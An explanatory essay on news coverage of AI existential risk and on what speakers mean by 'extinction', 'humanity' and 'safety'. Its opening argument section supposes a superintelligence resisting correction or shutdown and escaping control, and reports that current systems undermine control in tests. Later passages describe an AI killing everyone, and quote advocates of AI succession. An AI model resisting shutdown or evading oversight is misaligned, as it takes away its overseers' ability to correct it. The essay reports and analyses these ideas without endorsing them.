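# How journalists report existential risk from AI, and what speakers mean by its key terms

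## The warning, the people who give it, and how it becomes news

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could end humanity. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that usually covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. For years the idea circulated mainly among a small community of researchers, philosophers and donors. General news organisations began covering it in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and most people have since seen the warning in a headline.

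### The argument

The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge, so a system may end up with a goal they did not intend. While the system is weaker than its operators, they can notice the fault and correct it, or switch the system off. A system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which researchers call a superintelligence, might anticipate the correction. Almost any goal would give it a reason to resist, since it can achieve nothing after a shutdown, and its abilities would give it the means. If it permanently escaped control, people's survival would depend on whatever goal it happened to have.

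Every step of this argument is open to dispute. Such a system may never exist, developers may learn to give it the right goals, and people might lose control and still survive. *Loss of control* is also a broader term than the argument needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it both for systems that actively undermine the controls on them and for people passively handing over control with no clear way to get it back. In certain test scenarios, today's systems do use limited abilities to undermine control. These results are evidence about components of the danger, but they do not show that any current system could bring about the whole of it.

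### Who speaks about it

The most quoted people who give the warning are the heads of the leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who continue to build the technology. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and make them pursue the goals their designers intend, give the same warning from universities, nonprofits and the laboratories themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio lend it the most scientific authority. They are two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks on which modern AI depends.

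The third, Yann LeCun, thinks the argument is wrong. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted a tweet in which he described AI researchers' usual reaction to "these prophecies of doom" as "face palming". Three years later he had not changed his mind, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he considered Amodei "deluded".

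Other critics focus less on the odds of a catastrophe than on the present harms that talk of catastrophe distracts from. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) said companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They blamed the neglect of these harms on longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and called it a "dangerous ideology".

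Many people don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has many real risks and is already doing harm, but dismisses the end-of-the-world scenarios as absurd. A reporter who classifies every scientist as "worried" or "not worried" will get him wrong.

### From the pause letter to the 22-word statement

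The warning entered general news through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories explained their request by asking whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

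The letter was so broad that reporters had to choose what to emphasize. The headline of Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) quoted the letter's vaguest phrase. The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* opened with "fears of a threat to humanity" and later introduced the question about nonhuman minds with the words "more speculatively". GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) told readers that the catastrophic risks came "out of the realms of science fiction". More than 1,000 people had signed by then, but the Reuters and BBC headlines both named only Elon Musk.

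Two days later, Reuters reported on the letter's backers in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, for which it interviewed researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Gebru and Bender, said that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected for a different reason. In her research on existential threats, she had argued that the AI of the day could already worsen them, for instance by influencing decisions about nuclear war, without reaching human-level intelligence. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied that the campaign was an attempt to slow Musk's competitors and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

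In the second event, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a much shorter statement. Its single 22-word sentence calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short so that people who disagreed about the nature of the risk, or about what to do, could still sign.

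That helped the sentence attract signatures but made it hard to report. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so reporters supplied them. The Associated Press headline *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) turned a request about priorities into a claim about what AI is doing. Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened with AI models that could "soon" be smarter than people, and with the need for limits so that they do not "take control over humans or destroy the world". The 22-word sentence doesn't mention the timing, the limits or the seizure of control. The BBC looked for a mechanism on the center's website and listed four disaster scenarios from it. In one of them, people only become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*, in which humans are still alive. Other outlets doubted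 the warning, including Popular Science, which suggested it might be more hype in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

Goudarzi (2023) covered the statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the Manhattan Project. The magazine sets the Doomsday Clock, a yearly estimate of how close the world is to a man-made catastrophe. Goudarzi asked why anyone with such fears about a technology would keep releasing and improving it. She quoted a tweet in which Bender said that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices.

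A week later the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) asked the *Bulletin*'s editor in chief, John Mecklin, about the warnings. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin said they would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously and begin to manage it. He took no side on whether the danger was real, and pointed to "significant differences of opinion" among scientists and policy experts about whether a machine superintelligence will ever exist, and how soon. The interviewer thought Goudarzi's article somewhat sceptical. Mecklin replied that it simply reported the statement and the differing views of it, and defended it by saying that the *Bulletin* has always printed conflicting views. His description leaves out Goudarzi's own suggestion that it might be time to "put the brakes on". CJR's own writers went further than Mecklin, and suggested that the debate among experts seemed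 in itself to make AI an existential question. That is a weak test, since experts also debate dangers that never materialise.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Communication researchers call what those reporters did with the 22 words framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can include a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though a text need not contain all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

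What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as "200 people will be saved", and by 22 percent when the same option was described as 400 deaths. Entman also thought that reporters could follow every rule of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because a few scattered opposing facts do not amount to a rival account.

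Agenda-setting concerns an earlier step, which is whether people think about a subject at all. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked each voter to name the key issues and compared the answers with how much space and prominence the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news gave those issues. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items. McCombs and Shaw warned that this did not prove the media had set the voters' priorities, and editors may follow public concern as well as lead it. Later work, including controlled experiments, makes the causal reading more credible. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counted more than 300 published studies and reported that the vast majority of comparisons gave correlations of 0.5 or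 higher.

This influence has limits. Saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not sway the American public, which judged the affair irrelevant to his performance in office. McCombs found the strongest effects among people who consider a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. Many readers seem to feel this way about AI risk, though none of these studies dealt with AI.

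### One event, three headlines

The release of the 22-word statement can carry at least three headlines, all accurate. The table sorts them by three of Entman's functions.

| Headline | Problem | Cause | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and company chiefs call extinction risk a global priority | Humanity could die out | Future AI systems | International action |
| Rival AI chiefs sign extinction warning while racing to build faster | Companies are making what they say they fear | Competition | Restraints on the companies |
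| Extinction warning distracts from harm AI already does, critics say | Bias, data theft, misinformation | Companies that build and sell AI now | Transparency and accountability |

The moral judgment, Entman's remaining function, changes most between the headlines. Nobody is at fault in the extinction headline. In the rivalry headline the signatories look like hypocrites, and in the present-harm headline they look like people hiding what they have done.

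A reader who sees only the extinction version will not learn that three of the most prominent signatories run competing laboratories, or that LeCun thinks the idea is overblown. The rivalry version has good support, since Roose described industry leaders as "furiously racing" one another, but it leaves out the signatories who had no AI product to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic specialists among the signatories, and Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely. A motive also doesn't determine whether an argument is sound. The press release notes that Meta's leaders had not signed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm simply serves the industry's interests.

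The present-harm headline reports a serious objection, but makes present harm and existential risk look like alternative concerns. Hendrycks told the BBC that they "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", and the press release called it crucial to address the harm that people were already feeling. The headline also doesn't indicate why Hinton or Bengio is worried.

Quoting the other side lower in a story may not offset the headline. The BBC ran its story under an extinction headline but quoted the critics at greater length than the supporters. By Entman's account, extinction may still be the dominant frame, although he cautioned that a frame in the text does not guarantee an effect on the reader.

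### Why the subject is hard to report

Reporters can check most warnings against past accidents, test results or death tolls. Human extinction has no precedent, so they have to rely on forecasts and on evidence about parts of the argument. Will Knight of *WIRED* says in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, "There's just no way of knowing a lot of this stuff". The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told the BBC that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for such disasters. He was judging the systems of 2023 or earlier, so a reporter who repeats his statement in 2026 is quoting an opinion about older systems.

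The people who know most about the newest systems usually work for the companies that make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that much of what developers know remains proprietary, and that commercial considerations often discourage them from sharing their risk assessments. Reporters therefore depend on sources who may gain from making the technology sound powerful or safe. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he discussed plans for a new company, AMI Labs, in the interview that Forlini published. Nonprofits depend on donors, and Freethink published a complaint that reporters rarely mention the few wealthy people who fund much of the work on existential risk. The complaint is partly fair, although its author is a committed opponent of those nonprofits and calls the doomsday headlines that followed ChatGPT's release "mass hysteria".

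News organisations have an interest of their own. The same article describes a since-deleted tweet in which Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case scenarios.

Credentials do not settle the matter either, as the split between LeCun and his two fellow prizewinners shows, and neither does experience inside a laboratory. In September 2026 an extinction warning from a former Anthropic researcher divided scientists and officials, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Marcus thought the researcher was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but much less well placed to say whether they are right. He complained that reporters too rarely make that distinction.

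## What speakers mean by "existential risk", "extinction" and "humanity"

The 22-word statement of May 2023 warned of "extinction" without defining it. By then, philosophers had spent two decades defining a broader term, "existential risk", and their definitions include outcomes in which everyone lives out a normal life. Some of them also use "humanity" to include beings that no biologist would classify as human. People who read these words in the news and take them in their everyday sense may misunderstand what a speaker fears and, even more, what the speaker hopes for.

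### Definitions that cover more than extinction

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, and if it came about, it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

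Bostrom uses "terminal" to include fates other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for a single person. He says a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be "extremely horrible" but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. Only the bang resembles what most newspaper readers would call extinction. Bostrom also thought it "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster, from all causes together, below 25 percent. A reporter who turned that into a one-in-four chance that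 everyone dies would have changed the claim, because the figure covers all four classes.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* printed the following year, kept both halves of the definition and added two qualifications. The extinction now had to be "premature", and the lost potential had to be for "desirable" development. If people last until the universe can no longer support them, and have made good use of the time, Bostrom calls the ending an existential success. He also renamed the classes:

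- **Human extinction** comes before humanity reaches "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve.
- **Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never gets there.
- **Flawed realization** means that humanity gets there but wastes most of the value it could have created.
- **Subsequent ruination** means a good start that later goes permanently wrong.

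Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a commentary from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies these risks). Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would other events. Maheshwari's review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, mentions a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. *Existential risk*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to align AI, lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an example.

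### Who belongs to "humanity"

In ordinary English, "humanity" means everybody alive. The philosophy paper *'Humanity'* takes this definition from the Cambridge English Dictionary and suggests that a random person would probably give roughly the same one. Bostrom and Ord both use the word differently and explain why.

In the later paper, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because the biological boundary of a species, which depends on such things as who can interbreed with whom, has no obvious connection with what makes people valuable. If people altered themselves until they no longer qualified as *Homo sapiens*, he writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became. He adds that permanently preventing any such change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

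The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, takes the same position in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It says that to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines" would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but might be one if the new beings had a far worse quality of life than humans do.

Ord argues that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so if they die out, nobody may be left who can try to do what is right. But if people give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", Ord wants the word "humanity" in the definition to include them. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, a podcast interview about the book, Ord also remarked that a broader definition of humanity would reach back further than the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

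In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues against defining existential catastrophe simply as the extinction of the human species. She points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. She adds that "we should not fixate on the disappearance of the human species per se", because our successors might evolve into a distinct species.

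That is hard to dispute when the change is slow, since nobody would have to die early for our descendants to become another species over a million years. It is much easier to dispute when people build machines that replace them within a few decades. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions don't distinguish between the two cases, provided that what comes afterwards is good enough. Most of the disagreement over the word "humanity" is about replacement by machines.

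Read literally, Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" would survive even if an AI killed everyone, because the AI would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. He plainly did not intend this, since the 2002 paper classes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind as a bang, in which such life goes extinct. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants" because a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had gone, and its fate would not be part of humanity's future.

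Not everyone in the field uses the broad sense. The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its topic page *Human extinction* defines the term as "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens". In 2015 the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, described an existential risk as a threat to "the existence of our entire species". Émile Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by IEET, quoted that sentence and treated it as the more common usage. Torres has since become the best-known critic of the broad sense.

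### Torres's argument

Torres is a philosopher and historian who, by their own account, belonged to the movement they now criticise from 2009 to 2019. Twelve days after the 22-word statement appeared, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, told readers of *Salon* that some of its notable signatories did not mean by "extinction" what most people mean. The article distinguishes three kinds:

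- **Terminal extinction** means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- **Final extinction** means that it disappears and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction** means that it leaves successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres applies these terms to a stock example in which someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* is gone, but not final extinction, because the machine is a successor of sorts. Torres argues that the people who worry about such a machine call the outcome a catastrophe because a universe of paperclips contains nothing of value, and that they would see "a cause for rejoicing" if the successors were conscious and flourishing.

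Two years later, Torres (2025) made the case more carefully, for an audience of doctors, in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, a peer-reviewed article in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Torres concludes that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is "meaningless" until the speaker explains it. One speaker may want to preserve our species, while another may hope to replace it. Speakers may also disagree about what makes extinction bad. For some, it is the suffering and death of the eight billion people now alive, which Torres calls Going Extinct. For others, the larger loss is Being Extinct, because all the people who could have lived later never will.

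Torres (2026) gives the most recent and strongest version of this argument in *The Media Is Failing Us*, which lists questions journalists should be able to answer. Torres argues that AI companies warn about only one way our species could die out, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone. Torres thinks that even if the superintelligence had the goals its makers want, "our biological species will almost certainly die out."

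### What the definitions permit and what their authors want

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) is right that Bostrom, Ord and the Future of Humanity Institute define "humanity" in a way that can include successors. Torres also accuses people who use the word this way of "linguistic tricks", which is harder to accept because all three stated their definitions openly. But few newspaper readers will see those papers, and a philosopher who uses the academic sense in an interview can mislead them without meaning to.

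A definition is poor evidence of what its author wants. Bostrom writes that the end of *Homo sapiens* "need not be" a catastrophe, but this does not show that he wants it to happen. His claim also holds only under certain conditions. For example, he counts a world of machines without consciousness as a failure, however rich and capable it is.

Bostrom clearly wants the posthuman option kept open, but he does not seem indifferent to the people who would have to live through the change. In the 2002 paper, he raises the possibility that a desirable posthuman world would contain "as many as possible of those persons who are currently alive", since many of us very much want not to die. He leaves the underlying moral question unresolved. The passage shows concern for living people but not for the species as such, and nothing in it suggests that he would mind if the last members of *Homo sapiens*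 chose to become something else.

Ord writes about such a change more as a hope. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, another article by Torres, quotes Ord as writing that keeping humanity forever as it is "may also squander our legacy". Ord thinks that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". A review of the book in The New York Review of Books likewise describes a future in which our descendants explore "modes of thought beyond our present understanding". Torres concludes that people with such views are mostly indifferent to the end of *Homo sapiens*. The quotations show that Ord does not regard an unchanged species as the final goal. But he writes about *us* being transformed, which is different from machines replacing us, and he does not say in these passages that anyone's death would be acceptable for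 the sake of that change.

Torres later drew much the same distinction in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), between a "coexistence view", in which posthumans arise and ordinary people live on beside them, and a "replacement view", in which posthumans take over and our species dies out. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written hopefully about greatly extending human life and uploading minds to computers, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres links Amodei's hopes to extinction by predicting that in a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would be useless and would use up valuable resources, so there would be no reason to keep them.

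This might be a good prediction. It resembles the standard argument about misaligned AI, in which a powerful system has no reason to spare the people in its way. But it assumes that posthumans would value ordinary people only for their usefulness, which anyone hoping for coexistence hopes is false. Amodei shares the hopes that the argument starts from, but that doesn't mean he accepts its prediction about what would happen. It is accurate to report that Torres argues Amodei's plans would end in extinction, but inaccurate to report that Amodei favours extinction.

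The argument is weaker still when Torres applies it to the 22-word statement. Torres admits that not all the signatories hold this worldview. Torres also claims that at least 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funding came from people who do, but donors don't determine what Geoffrey Hinton or a climate scientist means by a word. The ambiguity also has little effect on the warning. If an AI kills everyone and then fills the universe with paperclips, humanity is lost under every definition. The choice of definition does affect what counts as a good outcome, so it is most worth asking speakers for theirs when they discuss good outcomes.

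### People who want AI to take over

Some speakers are much more explicit. In June 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future ...". Faggella says the guests included founders of AI companies and researchers from all the top Western laboratories. Torres quotes his definition of a worthy successor as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly let it run the government and decide the future of life in place of humanity. Faggella thinks that building one should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. His definition is about who governs, and it does not require that people die, though it does not guarantee their survival.

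In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if we could make artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet to them. He reasoned that resources are finite, and that those keeping a human alive might one day support such creatures instead. He called the argument speculative.

Others mix prediction with approval, and it can be hard to tell how much of each there is. In 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully" expected humanity not to last another hundred years, and suggested ways to speed up its replacement by machines. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), calls succession to AI "inevitable" and says we should not resist it, even though the machines might "displace us from existence". The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects only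 that humans "will not remain the crown of creation", and thinks that's okay. Torres puts all three on a spectrum of "pro-extinctionism", but in that remark Schmidhuber accepts only that humans will lose their rank.

Two frequently quoted examples need extra care. According to a book by Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page regards digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres takes the wording from that book, so it is Tegmark's account of Page's opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most vehement opponents of building superintelligence, has said in answer to a hypothetical question that he would sacrifice all of humanity to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun, if this were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get them.

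Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, has made conflicting statements about whether the future it wants must include humans. Truthdig quotes the investor Garry Tan, who identifies with the movement, as denying that e/acc means "replace humans with robots". One issue of the movement's newsletter calls human flourishing a core value. Another says that e/acc "isn't human-centric", and that consciousness is good as long as it flourishes. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who leads the movement, said yes when asked whether the consciousness he wants to preserve could be nonhuman. Torres suspects that the reassuring statements are marketing. The statements may also conflict because the people who made them disagree, which is a reason to attribute each one to its speaker.

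It is not clear how common pro-extinctionism is. Torres considers it "closer to the mainstream" than to the fringe in Silicon Valley. The evidence is a collection of quotations, Faggella's account of his own guest list, and a remark by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. This shows that the view has some influential supporters, but it isn't enough to estimate what percentage of people hold it.

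### The TESCREAL label

Torres and Timnit Gebru call the worldview they see behind all this TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these are visions of a posthuman future in space, but many effective altruists mainly want to give money to charities that work.

One problem with the label "TESCREAList" is that its meaning has changed. In the *Salon* article, it meant anyone who accepted more than one of the seven ideologies. By October 2026, Torres was using it for anyone who accepts "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". Under the earlier definition, a person could qualify by accepting effective altruism and longtermism without wanting to become posthuman. The later usage makes that wish part of the worldview, so TESCREALists have it by definition.

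The label also makes it easy to attribute one member's opinions to everybody else. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022), the writer Erik Hoel uses longtermism to argue against technologies that might make us "unrecognizably inhuman", although the label would lead a reader to expect the opposite. On AI itself, the bundle includes people who want superintelligence immediately and people who want to prevent it. Torres replies that this disagreement is shallower than it looks. Elon Musk says he is on the side of the humanists, but Torres thinks "he's worried about what might replace us" and not about replacement itself.

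The label has some basis in history. The fear of superintelligence and the hope of a posthuman future developed in the same circles, and often in the same papers, as Bostrom's 2002 article shows. A reporter can explain this without deciding whether seven movements amount to one ideology. Sigal Samuel of *Vox* has used a narrower term, "AI successionists", for people who want to hand the world over to AI even if humans go extinct. Torres dislikes that term because it leaves out those who hope to become digital themselves. Its narrowness is an advantage in a news story because the term identifies people by something they have said they want.

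### Values inside the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who call the study of human extinction "commendable and overdue", make a related criticism without using the acronym. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that the standard definition of existential risk rests on three contested moral positions. The first is transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, no matter who has it or when they live. The third is strong longtermism, the view that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. If "potential" means all the value that advanced technology could one day create, a person who rejects these positions has little reason to accept the list of catastrophes that follows from them.

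Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Many people would be delighted with that, but Bostrom would have to class it as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. The example is fair, because Bostrom describes the other classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and the Future of Humanity Institute states that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe.

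Cremer and Kemp believe that few people would agree with this, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure measures what the public thinks about a billion quiet years, and Cremer and Kemp call for much more research on what people want from the far future.

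Bostrom had already conceded part of this point, writing that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". But he argued that people with very different values should want to prevent it, since they might feel loyalty to a shared human project, for instance, or a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why many moral theories would oppose *extinction*, but not why anyone should put the far future first. They propose studying how a catastrophe might happen separately from what would make it bad. Reporters could do the same by finding out which event a speaker expects before asking why the speaker thinks it would be bad.

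### Extinction without a scenario

Speakers can define the outcome without explaining how it would come about. In 2023 the computer scientist Nello Cristianini objected that people were using the word "extinction" without offering a scenario. This is a serious gap, because without a scenario it is hard to know what evidence would count for or against the warning, or even whether the speaker means that literally everyone dies. The 22-word statement does lack a scenario, but the literature behind it offers some. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device.

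News coverage has become more concrete since then. *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), an item in the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, quotes an article with several scenarios. An AI might launch a bioweapon attack or a global drone war, set off a nuclear bomb, or hoard the world's economic resources and leave people without food, housing or medicine. This partly answers Cristianini, but the scenarios differ greatly in scale. One nuclear bomb would not kill everybody. The article introduces hoarding as a way to destroy "human society", and some people might survive that.

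That month, the physicist and science communicator Edwar Davila Montenegro wrote in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that a forecast "requires a clearly defined event". A major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different events, and evidence that AI could contribute to a cyberattack does not establish how likely extinction is.

### Five outcomes, three meanings

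"Humanity is lost" can mean that *Homo sapiens* has died out, that it has died out without leaving worthy descendants, or that humanity's long-term potential is permanently lost. The table applies each meaning to five outcomes.

| Outcome | *Homo sapiens* has died out | No people or worthy descendants remain | Long-term potential is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes, unless the AI counts as a descendant | Yes, unless the AI's own future has great value |
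| A disaster kills most people, but the survivors recover | No | No | No |
| People choose to give way to digital beings | Yes | No, if the beings count as descendants | No, if the beings' future goes well |
| People live comfortably but permanently lose control | No | No | Usually yes |
| People survive, but progress stops for good | No | No | Yes for Bostrom, though many would disagree |

**An AI kills everyone.** The exceptions in this row come from the broad sense of "humanity". Ord would not count a paperclip-making AI as a moral agent, and Bostrom would see no value in the universe it created. A conscious and flourishing AI that had murdered its makers might pass both tests. Torres's criticism is strongest here, because the definitions might not class the massacre as an existential catastrophe. Ord and Bostrom could still condemn it as the worst crime in history. Bostrom notes that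 whether something is an existential catastrophe and whether it is bad overall are separate questions.

**Most people die, but the survivors recover.** This is not an existential catastrophe under any of the three meanings. A war that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million alive, and if they rebuilt, the war would not count as existential. A disaster that a researcher calls "not existential" may therefore still kill billions. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second also prevents every later generation from existing. Torres disagrees with Parfit, and in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025)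 denied that there is any sharp break between 99 and 100 percent.

If digital beings replace people, the human species has ended, even if everybody agreed to it and nobody suffered. Whether *humanity* has ended depends on what the new beings are like. Torres notes that some writers require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours, and Bostrom wants them to be conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so people might make the change and never find out whether humanity had survived. Writers also disagree about whether a person would survive having their mind uploaded. Bostrom assumes that a successful upload would preserve the person's memories, values and consciousness. Torres thinks the upload would be somebody else, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards uploading as a very sophisticated form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, a voluntary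 replacement by uploading would kill everyone who took part.

**People lose control but live comfortably.** This is the *Wall-E* scenario from the Center for AI Safety's website. Everyone is alive, so it is not extinction in either sense. Ord describes our potential as what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human, and people who can no longer choose their direction have lost most of that. Bostrom's definition is less clear here because it depends on how much value the future contains. If the AI in charge produced nearly everything worth having, little value would be lost. Faggella would call the outcome a success if the AI were worthy of being in charge. Some surveys of researchers combine this outcome and extinction in a single question, so journalists cannot report the answers as a forecast of either one alone.

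The technical meaning of "existential catastrophe" is furthest from the everyday one when people survive but progress stops. In Cremer and Kemp's example, nobody is killed, conquered or replaced, and people live well for a billion years. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, but a headline writer who rendered that phrase as "the end of humanity" would wrongly suggest that people had died out.

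## What speakers mean by "safety"

Hardly anyone defines "safety", because it looks like an ordinary word, although philosophers have published definitions of "existential risk". When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that critics expected being a public company to test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Readers might understand that commitment in different ways, and a company can do well at one kind of safety and badly at the others. One reader might take it as a promise to keep AI under human control, another as a promise to keep it away from terrorists, and a parent might think of a child talking to a chatbot.

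### Five dangers, one word

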